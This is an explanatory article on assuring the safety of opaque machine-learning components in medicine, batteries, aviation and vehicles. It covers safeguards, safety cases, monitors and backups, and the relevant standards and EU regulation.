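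The theorem proves that such a pair of models can exist, but it does not show that ordinary models contain such a flaw. It also concerns only what tests can establish before a model is used. If a hidden feature makes the battery network overcharge a cell, the voltage switch still opens. The theorem therefore matters most for components such as the tumour detector, which have no equivalent safeguard.

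**Explanations can also mislead.** Sánchez points out that many explanations are approximations calculated after the answer. They can change when the input changes slightly, and two methods can give contradictory explanations of the same answer. A persuasive explanation may make a doctor trust an answer more without helping them recognise when it is wrong. In the asthma case, ChatGPT Health correctly described the patient's raised carbon dioxide as "an early sign you're not ventilating well". It then played down the danger, partly because the patient was "still speaking in full sentences". To a patient, this would look like a careful weighing of the evidence.

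Engineers can find some shortcuts without any explanation. The National Academies suggest mutation tests, which change details that should not matter. If replacing the snow in a photo with grass changes the network's label from "bear" to "dog", the network relied on the snow. But someone has to think to test the snow, whereas a tool that highlights influential parts of the image may reveal a shortcut that nobody suspected.

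Much of the disagreement disappears once it is clear who will use the explanation. Engineers checking for shortcuts the component has learned can test whatever an explanation suggests before release, so a misleading one mostly wastes their time. A doctor or plant operator who gets an explanation with each answer usually has no time to test it, and a misleading one can lead to a death. It makes sense to require explanations for engineers wherever no external safeguard limits the harm. Explanation methods also miss flaws, so they cannot be the main reason to trust the component. *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare* concludes that they are valuable for assuring safety but not sufficient.

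### What designers can still do

**The output should be easy to check.** During a colonoscopy, AI can mark a possible growth on the screen, and the doctor only has to look at that spot to check it. Sánchez reports a trial with 685 patients in which doctors found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 54.8 percent of patients with this help and 40.4 percent without it. Checking a diagnosis, however, takes almost as much thought as making one. In a trial with 50 physicians, those who could use GPT-4 scored 76 percent on difficult cases, those without it scored 74, and GPT-4 alone scored 92. Sánchez suggests that the physicians could not easily tell when to accept its advice, but the trial did not test this.

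A doctor can check the marks that an AI makes on an image, but has no mark to check when the AI misses a cancer. In a study of ten British breast-screening readers, the median detection rate for cancers that the AI missed was 71 percent without AI and 39 percent with it.

**A second reader** protects best against missed findings if they form an opinion before seeing the AI's. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes the ScreenTrustCAD study, in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. The AI could then send an image to a joint discussion even if neither radiologist had found anything, but it could not remove a radiologist's suspicion.

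The Swedish MASAI trial also used AI to save work. The AI's risk score determined whether one or two radiologists read each image, and the radiologists could see the AI's results. Among 105,934 women, AI-supported screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000, compared with 5.0 in standard screening, and the radiologists' reading work fell by 44 percent. Cancers that surfaced between screenings were no more common, at 1.55 per 1,000 compared with 1.76. The trial is much stronger evidence about the overall effect than the study of ten readers, which deliberately included many AI errors. It also shows that measuring whether patients do better can justify using an opaque component without explaining it, though the result applies to the particular AI and screening programme tested.

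A second reader, like a second model, helps only where its mistakes differ from the first's. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* reports that an AI gave its highest risk score to about 45 percent of the cancers diagnosed between screenings, so an independent AI reader might have flagged some cancers that radiologists had missed. A newer version of the AI did no better on cancers diagnosed between screenings, although it improved on those that radiologists had already found.

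Delaying an action or making it reversible can allow time to correct a mistake. For example, a bank can hold an agent's unusual transfer for a day so that the customer has time to object. A delay helps only if the mistake is likely to show before it ends. In emergency triage, the delay itself does the harm, so the cautious choice is to send a doubtful case to hospital, although sending patients who don't need hospital care makes everyone wait longer.

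Restricting a component to giving advice is safer than giving it direct control only if the person receiving the advice can recognise mistakes. Sánchez describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists saw suggestions that they believed came from an AI. When a suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80 to 20 percent among inexperienced readers and from 82 to 46 percent among the most experienced. The experiment exaggerated the problem by making 12 of 40 suggestions wrong. In another trial, planted errors in a model's advice misled physicians who had completed 20 hours of training in AI.

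Lawton, Porter and Habli (2025) warn in *Avoiding the AI 'Off-Switch'* that a clinician who merely approves an AI's decisions can become a "liability sink" who takes the blame for choices others made. Their project tested six kinds of decision support in mock consultations. *AI in dentistry and healthcare* lists the project's first recommendation, which is that AI should give clinicians information instead of recommendations. A doctor can check a statement such as "blood sugar has risen for three months" against the patient's records. But the tool can still mislead by leaving out something important.

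**A simpler model**, such as a short set of rules, lets engineers trace a wrong answer to the rule that produced it and change that rule. But a simple model may miss more. In *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage*, the rule-based NHS 111 symptom checker underrated the urgency of one of five emergencies, an acute eye condition, which ChatGPT and Gemini both recognised. It classified every non-emergency correctly, while both chatbots overrated the urgency of a kidney infection. Five emergencies are too few to show which kind of tool is safer.

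Leaving the component out removes its mistakes but also its benefits. In the MASAI trial, screening with AI detected 80.5 percent of cancers and standard screening detected 73.8 percent, so a hospital that rejected that system because it was opaque would probably miss more cancers.

### A test for choosing

Designers can go through the following questions in order and stop at the first "yes":

1. Would an instrument reveal the danger in time to prevent harm? If so, use external safeguards.
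2. Can someone check every output, including "nothing found", with much less work than doing the task? If so, require that check.
3. Can the action wait, or can someone undo it, until a mistake would show? If so, build in the delay or the means to undo it.
4. Does an interpretable model make about as few harmful mistakes? If so, use it instead.
5. Do people make fewer harmful mistakes with the component than without it? If so, use it as a second reader or adviser.

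If every answer is "no", they should leave the component out. The interpretable model comes before human supervision because people often follow wrong advice.

Answering the fifth question requires measuring how many of the component's mistakes a doctor catches. Suppose the component makes a harmful mistake in 5 percent of cases, and a doctor working alone does so in 3 percent. If the doctor catches 60 percent of the component's mistakes, harmful mistakes remain in 2 percent of cases, so the component helps. If the doctor catches only 30 percent, they remain in 3.5 percent of cases, and the doctor would do better alone. The doctor has to catch more than 40 percent for the component to be worth using, and a higher share if the doctor also overrules some correct answers. A hospital can estimate the share a doctor catches by adding old cases with known AI mistakes to the doctor's ordinary work.

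A tumour detector would usually reach the fifth question, and for the system in MASAI the answer is "yes". A chatbot that gives triage advice directly to patients also reaches it, but tests on written cases cannot answer it because they do not show what patients would have done without the chatbot. Until a trial answers it, the developer can deal with some dangers under the first question. In the asthma case, the patient had used a rescue inhaler four times without relief. Software could ask about that directly and send the patient to hospital regardless of the model's output.

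## Show an assessor that the safeguards are enough

Before the battery container's neural network can control real cells, an assessor has to agree that the container is safe enough. The assessor may work for a regulator, a certification body or an independent department of the company, and can't check the network's reasoning any better than its developers can. The company therefore has to present a safety case that holds even if the network is wrong.

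*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes how claims, arguments and evidence fit together in a safety case. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "the hardware trip disconnects the rack before a cell overcharges". Evidence consists of facts such as test results. The argument, which is easy to leave out, explains why those facts support the claim. For example, 300 successful trips on a test bench support a claim about the installed switch only if the argument gives a reason why the installed switch behaves like the tested one.

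### What the case contains

The main claim should be about the container, not the network. Neogi (2024), in *Approach and Guiding Principles for Developing AI/ML Components and their Standards*, a NASA presentation to the FAA, points out that the same machine-learning component can be safe in one system and unsafe in another. With the illustrative figures from the risk estimate, the case could look like this:

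| Part of the case | What the company states | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Main claim | The chance that the container hurts someone is below 1 in 30,000 per year | Everything below |
| Worst output | The network may send any current at any time, including the most harmful one | Wiring diagrams and tests showing that it controls nothing else |
| Safeguards | The software limit misses at most 1 dangerous command in 10, the hardware trip fails at most once in 100 demands, and containment fails at most once in 10 fires | Code review; 300 successful trips; a large fire test with calculations of heat and gas |
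| Independence | The limit and the trip have separate voltage sensors, and a fault in the AI's computer can't affect the trip | Tests with false readings, power cuts and forced crashes |
| Operating envelope | The network charges only one type of cell, between 5 and 40 °C | Calibrated thermometers; tests in which the software blocks charging in the cold |
| Monitoring in service | The company records every blocked command and every trip, and acts when either becomes too frequent | Logs and a written plan |

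Neogi recommends checking the component, the assumptions about its surroundings, and whether the two together make the system safe. Suppose the hardware trip opens at 4.25 volts, which suits cells that are full at 4.2 volts. If the company later installs cells that are full at 3.65 volts, the trip still passes every test of its specification but no longer prevents overcharging.

Assumptions about people need evidence too. The main claim relies on people being near the container in only a tenth of accidents, so the company has to show that firefighters will stay back when they see smoke. A written emergency plan is weak evidence of this, and a drill with the local fire brigade is better.

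### Gaps that assessors look for

Some gaps are easy to miss because every document in the safety case may be correct:

- The evidence may belong to an older version. Neogi expects developers to show that the software in use is the software they tested.
- A supplier may be able to change the model. Lee and colleagues note that many applications depend on another company's language model, which may change without notice. The owner then can't keep the approved version in place unless the contract guarantees it.
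- The comparison may be with something nobody has assessed. Lee and colleagues describe arguments that an AI is "no worse than" an existing human or automated system that never had formal approval. Such an argument can't establish how safe either one is.
- The AI may replace only part of what a person did. Neogi wants developers to identify the full human contribution to safety. An operator who adjusted a valve by hand might also have noticed a leak nearby.

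Assessors also examine the organisation that produced the evidence, including its staff's qualifications, its record with similar components and the way it collected its data. This matters most for an opaque component, because an assessor can't inspect the network to see whether somebody left awkward cases out of the test set.

### What the general safety standards allow

Industrial safety engineers mostly work with IEC 61508 and standards derived from it. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), or TR 5469, notes that mature standards of this kind do not cover AI, and that some forbid it. TR 5469 covers three uses of AI in connection with safety functions:

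- AI may work inside a safety function. An example is a network that detects people and stops a robot.
- Conventional safety functions may protect equipment that AI controls, as in the battery container.
- Engineers may use AI to design or develop a safety function, for example to write the code of the voltage trip.

TR 5469 also sorts AI technology into three classes. Engineers can develop Class I technology under existing safety standards. For Class II, those standards are not enough, but engineers can identify additional methods that give the required properties. For Class III, nobody knows a sufficient set of methods. A small model based on well-understood battery physics could be Class I, while a large vision network is more likely to be Class II or III.

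The class matters less when the AI is outside the safety function and separated well enough that it can't affect that function. An assessor can then give the external safeguards full credit without an explanation of the AI. Explanation matters much more when the AI performs the safety function itself. According to ISO/IEC, developers can show compliance where a known scientific relationship connects the inputs to the output, but this is hard where no scientific model of that relationship exists.

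TR 5469 is a technical report, so it provides guidance and sets no requirements. Its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, is a technical specification in several parts. Part 3, which will contain examples, was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026.

### How architecture lowers the demands on AI in aircraft

Aviation regulators grade functions by the harm their failure could cause. The grades, called *development assurance levels*, run from A, for failures that could destroy the aircraft, to E, for failures that do not affect safety. Levels closer to A require stricter development and more evidence.

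A monitor or backup can lower the level that the AI itself has to meet. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues, 2023) examines how far this works for common design patterns. The table applies that analysis to a function that needs level A.

| Arrangement | What happens when the AI fails | Level the AI must meet |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | Nothing stops the error | A |
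| AI with a monitor | The monitor blocks the output, and the aircraft loses the function | C |
| AI with a backup | The AI has to detect its own failure and hand over | C |
| AI with a monitor and a backup | The monitor switches to the backup | C |
| AI for some inputs, a conventional program for the rest | Nothing stops an error on the AI's share of the inputs | A |

Where the AI only has to meet level C, the monitor or backup has to meet level A. The backup pattern is a poor fit for neural networks, because there is little evidence that they can detect their own errors. Combining a monitor with a backup solves this problem and is the basis of the Simplex architecture and ASTM's drone standard.

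The last arrangement in the table doesn't lower the standard for the AI component, though it may look like a safeguard. One design for a drone's collision-avoidance system uses neural networks to save memory and power, and keeps a conventional lookup table for inputs on which the networks perform poorly. Only one of them produces the answer at any moment, so both have to meet the full standard.

**Engineers can lower the AI from level A to level C only under strict conditions.** The AI can't go below C, and they may take the credit only once. If they have already lowered a landing system from A to C because a separate system can take over from it, they can't then add a monitor inside the landing system and lower the AI's level again.

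The monitor must also detect every failure condition of the AI under all operating conditions, and no failure of the AI may disable the monitor. Fenn and colleagues think separation could prevent the AI from disabling the monitor, but they are unsure whether a monitor can detect every failure condition. They are also unsure whether an AI component can reach even level C, because engineers have no agreed way to measure its failure rate or demonstrate its assurance.

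This makes the aviation rule stricter than Braband and Schäbe's railway argument, in which a good enough guardian leaves the AI with no safety requirement. I think the railway argument is right where the guardian can detect every danger, as with the drone in its block of airspace. The stricter rule makes more sense when the guardian may miss some failures, because safety then depends partly on how often the AI fails.

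Sharing input software between the network and the monitor can also cancel the relief. Developers often run sensor data through software that cleans and rescales it before it reaches the network. If the monitor uses the same cleaned data, an error in that software can cause both to produce wrong outputs. Engineers must then either develop the cleaning software to level A or give the monitor its own path from the sensors.

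### What aviation regulators still want explained

The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, published in 2024, keeps the existing aircraft rules wherever they are adequate. Those rules require a system to perform its intended function without creating an unacceptable hazard, so monitors and backups can count as evidence of safety, as they usually do. Evidence about the AI itself is harder to provide, because conventional methods assume that a designer can explain every aspect of the design. The FAA holds the designer responsible for an AI system's behaviour even when nobody can explain it.

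The roadmap separates *learned* AI, which developers train and then freeze, from *learning* AI, which continues to change in operation. Because learning AI keeps changing, its safety case may be out of date by the next flight. The FAA plans to begin with lower-risk uses and develop its methods from experience. Neogi similarly recommends starting with functions that have clear requirements, outputs that somebody can check, and a way to intervene when an output is wrong.

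The FAA has not yet filled the gap. In June 2026 it published *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems*, which evaluates runtime assurance among other methods and recommends new AI-specific standards and certification processes. Its research ended in September 2024, so it doesn't cover later AI systems.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) opened a consultation on its first detailed AI proposals in November 2025. The proposals build on guidance that requires evidence about the data and training, and explanations suited to the people who develop, use or investigate the system. The guidance also provides for external safeguards where nobody can explain the AI component well enough. An assessor can therefore count these safeguards against the risk that remains, but not as a substitute for the required evidence and explanations.

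### Standards for road vehicles

UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, gives designers the most freedom. It requires a safety case but doesn't prescribe a particular technology or way of explaining a network. Designers can claim as much credit for an external safeguard as their evidence supports. The quality of the result depends heavily on the assessor, because a safety case can have all the required headings and still make a weak argument.

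ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adapts the existing road-vehicle safety standards to AI. It requires a safety argument based on safety requirements, data, training and testing. Monitors and other architectural measures contribute to that argument. Developers don't have to explain each output, but they must investigate the causes of the component's errors and show how they dealt with them.

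Car designers have also proposed relaxing a safeguard in a way that aviation would probably reject. Suppose a network estimates how well the tyres grip the road, and the system assumes the worst case, such as ice, when the estimate is too uncertain. An adaptive version tolerates more uncertainty when the traffic situation seems less risky, so that the car doesn't always drive as if on ice. Fenn and colleagues object that aircraft must keep a safety margin for conditions nobody foresaw. The adaptive version also relies on accurate perception to determine that the situation is low-risk, even though it is supposed to protect against perception errors.

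### European law

The EU AI Act imposes extra duties on "high-risk" AI, which includes many safety components. Article 15 requires such systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and names backup and fail-safe plans as ways to do this. External safeguards therefore count towards robustness, but the Act's other duties still apply, such as keeping logs and making the system transparent enough for its users to interpret the output. The Act doesn't require engineers to trace each output through the weights.

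In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed the definition of a safety component. A component qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, or if its failure would endanger people or property. A network that only optimises performance does not have a safety purpose, but its failure could still be dangerous. The definition does not specify whether to judge that danger with the external safeguards working or without them. If the safeguards are assumed to be working, a good voltage trip could take the battery network outside the high-risk rules.

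An AI monitor is less likely to be exempt from those rules, because the European Commission lists AI that detects abnormal system behaviour as an example of a safety function. A company that adds a second network to monitor the first may therefore take on more legal duties than one that uses a conventional trip. This is sensible, because people rely on the monitor when the main component fails.

The EU has a separate law for machines, the Machinery Regulation, which requires third-party assessment of some products. According to the European Parliament's summary, these include safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning. Manufacturers can avoid this assessment by using only conventional safety functions. The term "self-evolving" fits poorly with a network that developers freeze before sale, because it no longer evolves. The regulation also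 sets an operating envelope by requiring machines with self-evolving behaviour to stay within their defined task and movement space.

As of December 2026, the main dates are:

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation, which replaces the old directive |
| 2 December 2027 | The AI Act's high-risk rules for listed uses, including safety components in electricity supply |
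| 2 August 2028 | The AI Act's high-risk rules for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, and at the latest the new AI requirements for machinery |

The Northern Ireland Assembly's account of the change confirms the January date. The AI requirements for machinery come later because the July 2026 law took machines out of the AI Act's direct high-risk rules, and the Commission now has to write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation. In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, Ståhl and Romani (2026) criticise the resulting delay and describe a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a worker, so the emergency brake never engages. The compulsory assessment from January 2027 should cover many such systems, but the manufacturer and assessor will not yet have the detailed AI requirements.

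They also lack most of the technical standards. A product that conforms to an official EU standard is legally presumed to meet the matching requirements. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that only one such standard for high-risk AI, on quality management, had appeared. Until the others appear, a manufacturer has to justify its own way of meeting the robustness duty.

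### Duties after approval

An assessor approves a system based on assumptions that may turn out to be wrong once it is in use. UL 4600 uses *safety performance indicators*, which are measurements with a threshold. Crossing the threshold can warn, before anyone gets hurt, that a claim in the safety case may no longer be true.

The battery case assumes that each network sends at most one dangerous command a year. A company with 30 containers should therefore expect an average of no more than about 2.5 such commands a month, even when the safeguards work as expected. At that rate, if the commands occur independently, the chance of seven or more in a month is 1.4 percent, so seven would be a reasonable alarm threshold, with about one false alarm every six years. If the rate rose to four per container per year, the company would have an 87 percent chance of reaching the threshold in the first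 month. If the rate only doubled, the chance would be 24 percent, so the company should also watch the yearly total.

The response should be part of the approved case, so that nobody has to negotiate it during a crisis. After seven dangerous commands in a month, the company could halve the permitted current and stop all charging below 10 °C. If the hardware trip fails while a cell is overcharging, the company should switch off the network in every container and use the simple charging schedule until engineers have checked the other trips.

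**Incident reports** help other operators and the regulator. Under the AI Act, providers of high-risk systems will have to report a serious incident within 15 days of learning about it, within 10 days if somebody has died, and within two days if it seriously disrupts critical infrastructure. They will have to report if it is reasonably likely that the AI contributed, even if they don't know the cause. But these duties begin only once harm has happened, so the company has to track blocked commands and near misses itself.

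A useful report needs good records. In Ståhl and Romani's example, nobody can establish whether the sensors or the training data caused the failure. Neogi suggests recording the inputs, the state of the system and its surroundings, and the exact software version. The Machinery Regulation will require machines with self-evolving behaviour to allow recording of safety-related decisions, with the data kept for a year.

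After retraining, the company has to repeat the parts of the argument that depend on the network. The evidence for the voltage trip remains valid if the network still controls only the current and the cells are the same. Engineers should restart the count of dangerous commands and repeat the tests of the network and its safeguards together. If the new version can also control the cooling fans, the list of worst outputs changes, along with nearly everything that follows from it.

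The EU's transition rules let a company keep selling a high-risk AI system under the old rules if the first unit was on the market before the new rules apply and the design does not change significantly. A company might therefore delay retraining that would fix a fault, because the change could make the system subject to all the new duties.

The safety case may also need repeating when the network has not changed. Neogi describes one such situation, *criticality creep*, in which people gradually give a component more important work. If a hospital begins to rely on the battery container for backup power, people can die when the battery is empty. A safety case that treated "no output" as harmless is then wrong, even though the network, the cells and the safeguards have not changed since the assessor approved them.
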